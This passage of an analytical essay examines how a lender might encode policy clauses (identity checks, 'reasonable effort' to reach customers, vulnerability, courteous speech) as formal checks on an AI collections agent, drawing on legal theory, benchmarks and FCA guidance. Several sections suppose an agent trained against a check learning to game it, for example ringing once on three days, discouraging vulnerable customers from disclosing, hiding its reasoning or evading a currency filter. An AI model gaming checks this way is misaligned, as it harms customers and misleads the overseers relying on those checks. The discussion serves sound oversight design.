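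Suppose Amazon has chosen a reading of "used" and drawn a line, so that returned headphones count as used once a person has operated them for more than 15 minutes. The manufacturer then releases an update that lets idle headphones relay signals between nearby phones, and a pair relays the neighbours' signals for a week while sealed in its box on a customer's shelf. It is unclear whether a person has operated them. Moving the line to 10 or 20 minutes wouldn't help, because the doubt is about what counts as operating. Amazon could add a sentence about relaying, but words in it such as "signal" and "device" could raise similar doubts, and the next unforeseen case may not involve relaying.

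The same can happen to C1. Suppose a customer asks her own AI agent to sort out her debts, and the agent calls the lender and gives her correct birth date. The `verify_identity` tool returns "match", the lender's agent reads out the balance, and the formula for C1 returns "complied". But it isn't obvious that the lender has verified "the customer's identity" when the customer was not on the line. Whoever wrote C1 may well have assumed that callers would be people.

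### Vehicles in the park

Hart brought open texture into legal theory. His best-known example, from a 1958 exchange with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. As Schauer reconstructs the argument, Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought a judge has to consider what the law ought to be only in the penumbra. He was arguing against the legal realists, many of whom, he thought, had spent so long on difficult appeals that they underestimated how often rules are easy to apply.

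Fuller disputed that ordinary meaning settles even the core cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule against vehicles excludes it without asking what the rule is for. He also imagined a station with a rule against sleeping, which exists to stop people from living there, and asked whether a passenger breaks it by nodding off on a bench while waiting for a delayed train late at night.

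Schauer prefers the second example. Someone could argue that a truck bolted to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger is physiologically asleep. Schauer also thinks that Fuller's explanation undermines Fuller's case. If the words of a rule meant nothing apart from its purpose, the truck would present no conflict. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. Nobody would ask whether a bed of poppies planted as a memorial broke a rule against vehicles.

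Schauer therefore separates two things that "open texture" can cover. If a statute protects goldfinches and one of them explodes, the law becomes uncertain because its wording has become uncertain. In the case of the sleeping passenger, the wording is clear but the law gives a result that hardly anyone wants. The sealed headphones are a problem of the first kind, while the nurse who asked the lender to ring at 10 p.m. has a problem of the second kind, which no better definition of "call" or "9 p.m." would solve. A programmer can discover the first kind when trying to compute an atom whose value turns out to be unclear. The second kind is easier to miss because every atom has a clear value and the formula runs without errors.

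Hart did not distinguish very carefully between open texture and vagueness. Thornton argues that Hart's "open texture of law" differs from Waismann's open texture and is closer to ordinary vagueness.

### Why not add a default?

A programmer might reply that a policy can easily remove open texture by ending with a default, such as "in any case not covered above, the item counts as used". Every trace predicate has a similar default built in, so in that sense a formal check has no open texture.

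Hart considers a rule-maker who freezes the meaning of a general term by treating some features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient, whatever else may be true. This makes the rule more predictable, though Hart says it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He explains that rule-makers don't know all the combinations of facts that will arise, and partly for that reason their own aims are unfinished. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than access for cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car, because that question had never come up.

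So a default produces a verdict on the sealed headphones, but that verdict does not reflect any view Amazon has about relaying signals. By contrast, someone who chooses a reading or draws a line can look at the cases and decide between them.

That might be acceptable. Schauer criticises Hart for suggesting that rules must always remain open to new exceptions. A legal system can accept some bad results so that judges and police officers can't rewrite rules whenever they think they know better. A lender could likewise apply C1 and accept whatever result the formula gives when a customer's AI agent calls. It would be sensible for the lender to recognise that it is making this trade-off, and to have someone review strange cases afterwards.

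### Four models and one returns policy

Real policies mix these problems. Borkakoty and colleagues use "ambiguity" for any wording that allows more than one valid interpretation, including vague phrases such as "original or unused condition". They also count missing information as ambiguity. For example, in its policy, Amazon tells customers not to put items from different orders in one return but doesn't say what happens if they do. Amazon could fix this by adding a sentence.

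A language model found unclear passages in the policy, and two human experts checked the results. The test has 40 return requests, each of which depends on at least one unclear passage. The average request depends on about three. A simulated customer made each request under ten different personas, which gave 400 scenarios. Four models played the service agent: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B. The possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a person.

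All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2 percent of scenarios. They reached four different outcomes in 13.3 percent, and two or three in the rest. The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and compared the runs in pairs. Two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 4.2 percent, because four models agreeing at once is a much stricter test than two runs agreeing. In the fairer comparison, between pairs, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed in 21.1 percent of scenarios, while two runs of GPT-5 agreed in 34.2 percent. So switching models reduced agreement somewhat, but rerunning GPT-5 produced disagreement almost as often. Some of this variation came from randomness in the models' settings and in what the simulated customer said.

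The researchers started with 500 candidate tasks, which an expert cut to 60, and ran one model three times on each. They kept the 35 on which its answers varied and five on which they did not. The results therefore do not show how often agents would disagree about ordinary returns, most of which are presumably easy. A smaller airline test did not select tasks by whether answers varied, though a model checked that each task allowed several outcomes. In that test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose different outcomes in 47 of 100 scenarios.

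People also had trouble with the returns policy. For ten of the tasks, annotators marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose, and they disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten. In a separate exercise, pairs of annotators scored 15 finished conversations on five-point scales and gave identical scores only 23 percent of the time. This figure deserves less weight, because the scores were within one point 72 percent of the time and the difference between a 3 and a 4 is hard to define.

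Giving the agents a definite rule for each unclear passage raised their policy adherence by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. A judge model scored how well the policy supported what the agent said and did. The gain is modest, and some of it may be automatic, because a policy that contains the answer is easier to cite. Agents did better when the researchers clarified the policy itself than when they put hard constraints in the agent's instructions. The researchers don't report whether the models agreed more often in this experiment, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

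### Three coders and one Act

Even legally trained coders can differ widely when they translate the same statute into formal rules. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three such coders to translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into if-then rules. All three had worked together on a larger encoding project. In the first week they worked alone, on sections that allow fair dealing with a work for purposes such as research, parody and reporting the news. The similarity between their encodings averaged 4.27 percent.

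At the start of the second week, the coders met for two hours and agreed on a list of atoms. They then worked alone again, and the average similarity rose to 57.64 percent. The second week used different sections of the Act, so the meeting may not explain the whole increase.

The first figure probably overstates how differently the coders understood the law. One coder might write a single atom for "fair dealing for research", while another uses one atom for "the dealing is fair" and a second for "the purpose is research". Their rules would look different even if they agreed about every case. A shared list removes much of this difference, so two programmers working on the lender's policy would benefit from agreeing on what `discloses` means before either writes a formula.

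But the shared list did not remove every difficulty. Witt and colleagues found that the coders had also run into vagueness, phrases with more than one grammatical reading, and sections that overlapped with other parts of the Act. Lawyers can resolve many of these by looking at definitions, the purpose of the Act and earlier court decisions. Other difficulties cannot be resolved yet because they depend on facts that nobody has.

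Coders can also agree and all be wrong, so Witt and colleagues separate checking the code against agreed conventions from checking it against the law. Their example is "robodebt", an automated system that the Australian government used to recover welfare payments. Its code contained legal errors and applied them to everyone, which produced hundreds of thousands of false debts and a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion dollars.

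## "Reasonable effort" and what happens when a number replaces it

C3 requires a reasonable effort to reach the customer before closing the account. The lender's programmers could agree on what counts as a call, a letter and a closure, as the Australian coders agreed on their atoms, and still not know how to write C3 as a formal check, because the number of attempts is only a small part of what makes an effort reasonable.

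### What a reasonable effort depends on

Suppose an agent calls a customer on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each time on a number that the phone company reports as disconnected, and never uses the email address in her record. Another customer answers the agent's first email within an hour and asks the lender to close his account. The agent made three attempts to reach the first customer and one to reach the second, but most people would say it made a reasonable effort only in the second case.

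The judgment depends on what another attempt would cost, what the customer stands to lose, how likely the attempt is to work, and what the agent has already tried. Roughly speaking, another attempt is worth making if

```
p × V > c
```

where p is the chance that it reaches the customer, V is the value of reaching her, and c is the cost. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison for negligence in 1947, with the cost of a precaution on one side and the probability of an accident times the loss on the other.

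Suppose a call costs $1, and after five unanswered calls the chance that a sixth will succeed is 3 percent. If the closure would cost the customer $20, the sixth call is worth 60 cents and the agent can reasonably stop. If it would cost her $5,000, the call is worth $150 and the agent should keep trying. The call logs are identical, so a check that only counts calls gives the same result in both cases.

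A programmer could try to encode the inequality instead. The lender's records might give a decent estimate of p, and c is easy to find. V is harder to set, because someone has to decide what a warning is worth to a customer and how much of the lender's money that justifies. Any figure the programmer picks produces a fixed rule, though probably a better one than a count. The inequality also omits things that matter, such as a customer's request not to be phoned at work.

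### Effort duties in contracts and mortgage servicing

Courts face similar questions when a contract promises "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts". Lawyers often regard "best efforts" as more demanding, though American courts have often treated the two alike. In *Bloor v. Falstaff*, a 1979 case, a brewer had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales high. It then cut marketing, and sales collapsed. The court held that the brewer did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but could not consider only its own profits. An advertising budget fixed in the contract would not have expressed this duty, because what the brewer could afford changed after it signed.

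A duty in US mortgage law is closer to C3. The CFPB's *§ 1024.39 Early intervention requirements for certain borrowers* requires a mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, to make live contact with a borrower who has fallen behind, or make "good faith efforts" to do so, by the 36th day of the delinquency. The duty recurs with each payment due date while the borrower remains behind. The deadline is a fixed rule that a program can check, but "good faith efforts" is a standard, which the official commentary explains as "reasonable steps, under the circumstances".

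The commentary's main example is hard to reduce to a count of attempts. If a borrower has missed two payments in a row, good faith might require a phone call. If she has missed six or more and has not responded to earlier attempts, it might require no more than a sentence in her regular statement asking her to get in touch. The required effort falls as failed attempts accumulate, even though she is presumably closer to losing her home, because p in the inequality has become very small. A check that required three calls from every servicer would fail a servicer that did everything the CFPB might expect.

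A programmer could copy the two cases into a table, but would then have to decide what to do about a borrower who has missed four payments, or one who has missed six but answered twice. Both cases use the word "might", so even they are not firm commitments. The commentary also describes borrowers for whom the single sentence would not be enough, including some with hardship related to Covid-19. An amendment in the Federal Register (2025) removes the Covid-19 provisions and revises the paragraph on live contact, but it does not replace the phrase "good faith efforts" with a number.

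### Three attempts on three different days

Suppose the lender encodes C3 anyway, as a rule that requires three attempts on three different days before a closure. Reviewers then read the full records of 1,000 closures and decide whether the effort in each was reasonable. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Reasonable effort | Not reasonable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 850 | 60 | 910 |
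| Check fails | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The check is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It wrongly fails 50 closures, such as the one where the customer answered the first email, and wrongly passes 60, such as the one with three calls to a disconnected number.

The check agrees with the reviewers on 890 closures, or 89 percent, while a program that always returned "complied" would agree with them on 900. The check is still more useful than that program, because 40 of the 90 closures it fails are bad, or 44 percent, compared with 10 percent of all closures. A reviewer who read only those 90 would find two fifths of the bad closures by reading less than a tenth of the total. A pass is much less informative to the lender, since it lowers the chance that a closure is bad only from 10 percent to 6.6 percent.

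Now suppose developers train the agent against the check until all of the next 1,000 closures pass. The lender can't tell from those passes how many of the closures are bad. The agent might have learned to try the phone, then email, then a letter, and only 30 might be bad. Or it might have learned that the easiest way to pass is to let the phone ring once on each of three days, and 400 might be bad.

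Before training, the check failed 40 percent of bad closures and 5.6 percent of good ones, so a failure was about seven times as common among the bad ones. After training, every closure passes, so a pass is no longer evidence that the effort was good. A measure tends to stop working once people make it a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

The training could also make some good closures worse. To pass, the agent would have to contact the customer twice more, on two more days, before doing what he had asked, even though he had answered its first email.

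Training may or may not make the agent's efforts worse, and the check can't be used to find out. The lender can find out cheaply by having reviewers read a random sample of closures. A sample of 50 would include about 20 bad ones if the agent had learned the one-ring trick, and one or two if it had really improved.

### 52 programs for one speed limit

Even with a rule of "three attempts", the programmer has to decide whether a call that rings out or an email that bounces counts, and whether trying two numbers within a minute is one attempt or two. The CFPB had to deal with similar questions. Under its commentary, a conversation that the borrower started counts as live contact, but leaving a recorded message does not. One well-timed attempt can also count for two missed payments.

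An experiment on speed limits suggests how much such decisions can matter. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets, using speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits for the route.

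The researchers divided the students into three groups and gave each different instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Other students worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers also explained it aloud to the third group.

Each student worked alone on the same drive, which lasted about an hour. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), says a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. The route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none.

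Most of the difference between one ticket and 500 comes from the programmers' choices rather than the car's speed. The sensor took readings continuously, so a program could count each reading above the limit as an offence, or count a run of consecutive readings as one. A police officer with a speed gun never has to make this choice. The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Ars Technica reports that officers usually allow 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit, and that the "letter of the law" students in particular found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Some allowance seems fair, because the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed.

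The range from none to hundreds probably overstates how differently programmers would interpret one text, because the groups had different instructions. The students also had no legal training, and a traffic court would presumably have rejected a separate offence for every reading. But the students seem to have recognised that something was wrong with their programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own code, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

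Enforcers sometimes depart from a clear rule on purpose. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes a deliberate gap between the written strike zone and the automated system that calls balls and strikes. The lender could likewise decide that two attempts are enough if the customer replies to the second. But someone with authority over the policy should make that decision. Otherwise, a programmer might make it without noticing.

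A rule with numbers in it can still produce several results if there is no agreed reading of it. French income tax has many numbers, but the tax administration's lawyers wrote test cases that gave programmers an official answer to compare with their own. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang, a program that compiles the tax code, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. Election law is also largely arithmetic, but *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) runs the admissible readings of Italy's electoral law on the 2022 votes and finds that the choice between them changes who wins some seats.

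For C3, the nearest thing to official tests is the reviewers' 1,000 verdicts. Without something like them, the people who write a check may not notice its mistakes. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), 15 teams turned part of the US bankruptcy statute into a tool that advises ordinary users. The passage contained both definite and open-ended requirements. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law seem harsher than it is, even when a law student had helped, and the participants did not recognise the errors. The teams were small groups of students, so professionals with more time might do better, though Escher and colleagues point out that real legal software often has short deadlines too.

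### A floor instead of a substitute

"Three attempts on three different days" causes trouble because the lender uses it as a full replacement for C3. A weaker check, such as "at least one attempt", can be more useful if the lender treats it as a minimum. If every reasonable effort includes at least one attempt, then every closure that fails this check violates C3. A closure that passes may still violate C3, because one attempt is not always enough.

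Whether one attempt really is necessary depends on the exceptions. A customer might ring the lender and ask to close the account before the agent has tried to reach her. The mortgage rule has several exceptions like this. A servicer can rely on contact that the borrower started, has no duty to seek live contact while the borrower is in bankruptcy, and generally need not try again if it is already in ongoing contact with the borrower about ways to avoid foreclosure. The lender's floor should allow for similar cases:

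```
C3, floor:  for all x in Customers:
              (not closes(x)) W (attempts(x) or hears_from(x) or exempt(x))
```

Here `closes(x)` is true when the agent closes customer x's account, and `attempts(x)` when it calls or writes to her. `hears_from(x)` is true when she contacts the lender, and `exempt(x)` when the agent retrieves a record showing an exemption. The formula has the same shape as C1, and a program can compute every atom if the trace covers the whole history of the account.

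Each alternative in the brackets makes the floor easier to pass, so the floor catches fewer bad closures but is less likely to fail a good one. The programmer can also make the floor stricter, for example by ignoring attempts more than a year old, but then has to be confident that no reasonable closure relies on an older attempt.

No number of attempts would be sufficient, since the agent could call a disconnected number 20 times. But if the agent has discussed the closure with the customer, it has reached her, and further effort would have no purpose. The mortgage rule also treats success as enough, because it requires the servicer either to establish live contact or to make good faith efforts to do so. The lender can therefore use one check to find clear violations and another to find clear compliance. Applied to the original 1,000 closures, with more invented numbers, the result might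 be:

| | Reasonable effort | Not reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Agent discussed the closure with the customer | 600 | 0 |
| No attempt, contact or exemption | 0 | 15 |
| Everything else | 300 | 85 |

The two checks settle 615 closures without a mistake and leave 385 for someone to judge. The floor finds only 15 of the 100 bad closures. The three-day check found 40, but it also failed 50 good ones, so it was wrong more often than right when it reported a violation. The lender could let the floor block closures automatically, but it would be hard to justify doing so with the three-day check.

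A floor also loses less of its usefulness when developers train the agent against it. The agent might learn to make one perfunctory call, and the floor would then miss closures it used to catch. But a pass never meant that the effort was reasonable, so training gives the lender no new reason to trust one. The three-day count could still help reviewers decide which of the 385 closures to read first, as long as nobody trains the agent on it.

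## "If the customer seems vulnerable": conditions on facts that the trace does not record

A reviewer checking whether the lender made a reasonable effort to reach someone can look up every call, letter and email and still not know what "reasonable" requires. C4 tells the agent to pause collection and offer a specialist if the customer seems vulnerable, and here the definition can be clear but the facts missing. The lender might define a vulnerable customer as, for example, anyone whose partner has died in the past year, and a program could apply that test if it had the date of death. But if the customer never mentions the death, the date isn't in the trace.

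### Three readings of "seems"

C4 could apply when any one of these is true:

1. The customer is vulnerable.
2. The agent believed that the customer was vulnerable.
3. A competent observer of the conversation would have thought so.

In the short trace from the first section, the customer answers a suggested payment plan by saying "It's been a bad few months," and the agent ends the call. On the first reading, whether C4 applies depends on why the months were bad, which the trace does not record. Her husband may have died, or she may have been busy moving house.

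The second reading depends on whether the agent noticed the hint in her reply. It might have ended the call because it missed the hint, or it might have noticed the hint and ignored C4. Some agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the lender could log this. But written reasoning can leave out things that affected the decision, and if developers penalise an agent after it writes "she sounds vulnerable", it may learn to stop writing that. Privacy laws that depend on what someone believes raise the same problem.

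The third reading needs only the conversation, and a trace can hold most of that. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists signs of vulnerability to listen for. It would not bind an American lender, but it is detailed enough to be useful here. The signs include phrases such as "I can't pay" and "I can't hold on all day", which a transcript would contain, and shortness of breath, which it probably wouldn't. The trace does not contain the observer's verdict, so the check needs a judged atom.

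The lender also has to decide how much the observer sees. The FCA describes a case in which a broker sold credit to an elderly woman in her home. She told the lender that she wanted to go ahead, changed her mind over several phone calls, and then agreed again. After the lender had processed the loan, it emerged that she had dementia. An observer who heard all the calls would probably have been worried, but might have noticed nothing wrong from the final call alone.

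| Reading | What it depends on | What the trace holds |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is vulnerable | Her health, finances and recent life | Whatever she or her record mentions |
| The agent believed so | The agent's state during the call | Its actions, and its written reasoning if the lender logs it |
| An observer would have thought so | How the conversation would strike a competent person | The words, but no verdict |

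The readings often lead to different answers. A widow who deals with the call briskly counts as vulnerable only on the first reading. A man who invents a bereavement to delay a payment may seem vulnerable to both the agent and an observer without being vulnerable. Oddly, on the second reading, an agent that never notices signs of vulnerability can never violate C4.

Legal drafters face this problem too. British lending rules require policies for customers whom the firm "understands or reasonably suspects to be particularly vulnerable", in the FCA's summary. Read literally, the rule does not cover a firm that never suspects anyone, because even a reasonable suspicion has to be an actual one. The American rule on calling hours closes this gap by also covering what a collector should know.

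### A settled criterion without the facts

The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It names four drivers of vulnerability:

- Health, meaning conditions or illnesses that affect daily tasks.
- Life events, such as bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship.
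- Resilience, meaning a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks.
- Capability, meaning little knowledge of money or confidence in managing it, or poor literacy or digital skills.

The guidance treats vulnerability as a spectrum, which makes the term vague. It adds that not everyone with one of these characteristics is vulnerable. For example, someone with a serious illness may need no special treatment from a lender if they have plenty of savings and a helpful family.

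Even so, the FCA has turned much of this into a definite test. For its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), researchers interviewed 17,950 UK adults, and an algorithm checked their answers for characteristics of vulnerability. Each characteristic is in effect an answer to a survey question. For example, a person counts as in poor health if they have a condition that has lasted or will last at least 12 months and reduces their ability to carry out daily activities "a lot". The algorithm found at least one characteristic in 49 percent of adults, or 26.4 million people. By driver, the figures were 26 percent for resilience, 20 percent for life events, 17 percent for capability and 9 percent for health.

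This algorithm is much like a trace predicate. It takes a completed questionnaire and returns yes or no, with no judgment needed when it runs. It works because people answered the questions. The lender could install the same program, but it would have almost no input, because the agent's traces contain hardly any of the answers.

The choice of questions affects the result. The FCA's original list gave 44 percent for 2024, and the higher figure comes from a list that it expanded in 2022. Neither list covers domestic abuse or poor literacy, and the FCA says it left out some characteristics because they are too sensitive to ask about in a survey. The algorithm's criterion therefore differs slightly from the guidance's. A lender could accept that difference, but it could not apply the algorithm without the customer's answers.

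Better logging won't supply these facts, because no setting records an illness that nobody mentioned. Data-protection law also limits how much more information firms can collect about every customer, and it gives health data extra protection. In a joint statement, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, tell firms to identify the minimum personal information they need and to keep it up to date (FCA and ICO, 2026). Keeping it current is hard because many of these circumstances are temporary, and a customer who was in hospital in May could be fine by July.

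### Listed characteristics and account flags

If the lender knew which characteristics of vulnerability each customer had and paused collection for anyone with at least one, about half of all British adults would qualify. The share among people behind on their loans would be higher. The FCA found such characteristics in 76 percent of unemployed adults and 73 percent of those with household incomes below £15,000. In its guidance, it also lists over-indebtedness as a characteristic and missed payments as a warning sign. C4 would therefore apply to nearly everyone the agent calls, although the FCA says in the same guidance that not all customers in financial difficulty are vulnerable.

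A more practical trigger is a flag on the customer's account. Assume that the agent uses tools to request payment and to refer customers to a specialist. Then `collects(x)` is true when the agent requests payment from customer x, `offers_specialist(x)` is true when it refers x to a specialist, and `flag_seen(x)` is true when `get_customer` returns a record that marks x as vulnerable.

```
C4, flag:  for all x in Customers:
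             G (flag_seen(x) → (G (not collects(x)) and F offers_specialist(x)))
```

A program can compute all of this. An agent that never opens the record passes the check as written, so the lender should also require a call to `get_customer`, as it did for C2. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) found that human call handlers at some banks and building societies were not checking what their own systems recorded about a customer's needs.

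The larger problem is that someone has to set the flag. Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024), commissioned by the FCA, surveyed 1,500 people, about 1,000 of whom had characteristics of vulnerability. Only about four in ten of those 1,000 had ever told any financial firm about their circumstances. The share who had told a particular lender is almost certainly smaller.

Longer interviews with 20 people suggest why. A woman with a heart condition thought it had "nothing to do with" her financial providers. A man with a gambling addiction assumed that his bank would stop him gambling, which was not how he wanted to deal with it. Others felt ashamed, or believed that firms only wanted their money. Critical Research also found that people with mental health conditions or anxiety were among the least likely to say they were having difficulty. The flag therefore misses some kinds of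 vulnerability much more than others, so the lender can't assume that the vulnerable customers it knows about are typical.

Staff can also set a flag when they notice something, but many firms seem to notice very little. The FCA reports that 24 percent of portfolio managers with retail clients, and 49 percent of stockbroking firms with them, had identified no vulnerable customers. Their clients are presumably richer than average, but in the Financial Lives survey, 37 percent of adults in households with incomes of £50,000 or more had characteristics of vulnerability. A tiny firm might have no vulnerable clients, but it is hard to believe that about half of these stockbroking firms have none.

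### A detector and its false alarms

The lender could have software look for signs of vulnerability in each conversation instead of waiting for a flag. The FCA cites using AI to help identify vulnerability as an example of good practice. The FCA and ICO describe a firm that computed a vulnerability score from customers' transactions and chat messages, then used it to adjust the support each customer received. They don't say how accurate the score was.

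Accuracy matters a great deal here because most contacts may not involve a vulnerable customer. In an invented example, an agent has 10,000 contacts, and 5 percent involve a customer who is vulnerable in the sense the lender cares about. A detector catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
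| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 400 vulnerable customers, misses 100 and raises 950 false alarms, so about 30 percent of its flags are correct. To make half of them correct without catching fewer vulnerable customers, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

The proportion of correct flags also depends on how the lender defines vulnerability. If it counted anyone with a listed characteristic, and 49 percent of its customers had one, about 88 percent of the flags from a detector with the same two rates would be correct. The detector would be no better, but there would be fewer people for it to flag by mistake. In practice it would probably catch a smaller share of vulnerable customers, because many people with a listed characteristic show no sign of it on the phone.

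Whether 30 percent is good enough depends on what the lender does with a flag. If the agent responds by gently asking whether the customer needs any help, 950 unnecessary questions do little harm. If it pauses collection every time, the lender needlessly delays collecting 950 debts, and its specialists get 1,350 referrals instead of the correct 500. If a compliance check treats each flag as proof that C4 applied, it will wrongly report violations by an agent that was right to carry on with those 950 customers.

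The obvious way to measure a figure like 80 percent is to have reviewers read transcripts, mark the customers who seem vulnerable, and compare their marks with the detector's. But this tests the third reading of "seems". Suppose that only 300 of the 500 vulnerable customers gave any sign during the conversation. The reviewers would mark those 300, and a detector that caught 80 percent of them would find 240, less than half of the 500. The 200 who gave no sign would be counted as correct rejections. To test the first reading, the lender would have to find out about customers' lives in some other way, for example by surveying a sample of them as the FCA did.

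### Agents that never ask

What enters the trace depends partly on the agent, since customers often mention a problem only when someone asks. The FCA's 2025 review reports that, among people Critical Research surveyed who had disclosed a problem to their provider, just 19 percent felt the provider had encouraged them to do so. Most of them therefore seem to have brought it up themselves.

Under the FCA's guidance, staff should respond when a customer has told the firm about a need, when there are clear indicators of one, or when the file mentions one. If they see clear indicators, they should encourage the customer to say more, but the FCA does not expect them to go further in seeking out vulnerability. If a customer briefly mentions something that could be a sign of vulnerability, staff should follow it up, perhaps by asking sensitively whether it affects what she needs. They may reasonably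 stop if she clearly doesn't want to talk about it.

The guidance covers brief mentions such as "It's been a bad few months". An agent that replies by ending the call falls short of the guidance, but the flag formula still returns "complied" because the account had no flag and the agent did nothing that might have led to one.

Such a check can make the worse agent look better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents each speak to 1,000 customers, 50 of whom are vulnerable. The first agent asks everyone whether anything is making the debt harder to deal with. Thirty customers say yes, and it handles 27 of them properly but keeps collecting from the other three. The second agent never asks, but four customers volunteer the information and it handles all four properly. A check that applies only to recorded disclosures finds three violations by the first agent and none by the second,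 although the first helped 27 vulnerable customers and the second helped four. Developers who train agents against this check reward them for steering customers away from disclosing a vulnerability.

Human quality control can have the same blind spot. The FCA and ICO mention a firm that reviews at least 20 cases a month involving customers who called themselves vulnerable or whom staff had classed that way. This is a sensible way to check how the firm treats the vulnerable customers it knows about, but the sample cannot include any it overlooked. Sampling the unflagged contacts would be slow, because in the 10,000 contacts above a reviewer would have to read about 87 unflagged records for each missed customer, and might still not recognise that the customer was vulnerable.

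The lender could instead turn part of the duty into a fixed rule, by requiring the agent to ask a set question before it requests payment:

```
C4, ask:  for all x in Customers:  (not collects(x)) W asks_needs(x)
```

If the agent sends the question through a tool, this is as easy to check as C1. It requires more of the agent than the FCA requires of staff. It would also put some customers off, since Critical Research found that about a quarter of people with characteristics of vulnerability felt uncomfortable explaining their situation to a provider. Of those who felt uncomfortable, 19 percent did not know that the provider could do anything for them, so it might help a little to begin the question by saying what the lender can offer.

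But the formula doesn't capture whether a question was real or perfunctory, and firms already tend to measure what is easy to measure. The FCA found that some firms monitored whether staff followed the firm's process on calls, which does not directly show how customers fared. A later FCA review (of 38 firms, according to Panayi's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review*) found a similar problem. According to Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, the FCA asked firms how they had adapted their products for vulnerable customers, and many answered by describing how they identified them.

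Comparing agents' disclosure rates would reveal problems that no single trace shows. If the lender assigns customers to two agents at random, and 3 percent of one agent's customers disclose a vulnerability but only 0.4 percent of the other's do, the second agent is probably asking badly or not listening.

The lender can also create cases in which it knows the missing fact, as mystery shopping does by having people pose as customers with problems chosen in advance. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) reports that mystery shopping by the charity Money and Mental Health found that some banks identified signs of vulnerability and got customers to the right team more quickly. A lender can test an AI agent this way cheaply and on a large scale. It could have a language model play hundreds of customers, give some of them a recent bereavement and instructions to mention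 it only if the agent asks, and count how often the agent finds out. An agent that never asks would fail this test, but the test would cover only the kinds of trouble that the lender thought to include, and a simulated customer may be more forthcoming than a real one.

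## Rules about what the agent says and how it says it

C4 is hard to check because most of a customer's life happens outside the trace. C5 and C6 don't have this problem because they are about the agent's own words, which are all in the trace if the lender stores messages. The agent is assumed to write rather than speak, since a transcript of a phone call loses the sound of the voice. The difficulty is in deciding from the text whether an atom such as "the agent stated the fee" is true, which is much harder for some clauses than others.

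| What the clause requires | Example | Usable trace predicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Send the standard hand-off message | Yes |
| A fact, in any words | C5: state the fee | Only if the agent sends the fact through a tool |
| An act performed by speaking | Obtain consent; promise no refunds | Only if a tool call or a button stands in for the act |
| A manner of speaking | C6: be courteous and apply no pressure | No, apart from a few blatant violations |

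### Fixed wording

A clause that prescribes exact words is about as easy to check as C2. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, each with a written policy. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists the airline's requirements. Under one of them, an agent that transfers a customer to a person must call the transfer tool and then send a set message word for word. To check the wording, a program only has to compare two strings.

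Forbidden wording is nearly as easy to check. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent, and several of those a program can check are about speech. One requires the agent to quote prices only in US dollars, so the program looks for currency symbols and mentions of prices. Another program looks for strings shaped like passport or card numbers. An agent could probably get past the currency check by writing "about ninety quid", but a programmer can extend the check whenever a new evasion turns up.

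Finding the required words in a message does not show that they served their purpose. A fee notice is presumably required so that the customer knows the fee, but an agent can put the notice at the end of a long message about something else, or follow it with "but don't worry about that".

### A fact in any words

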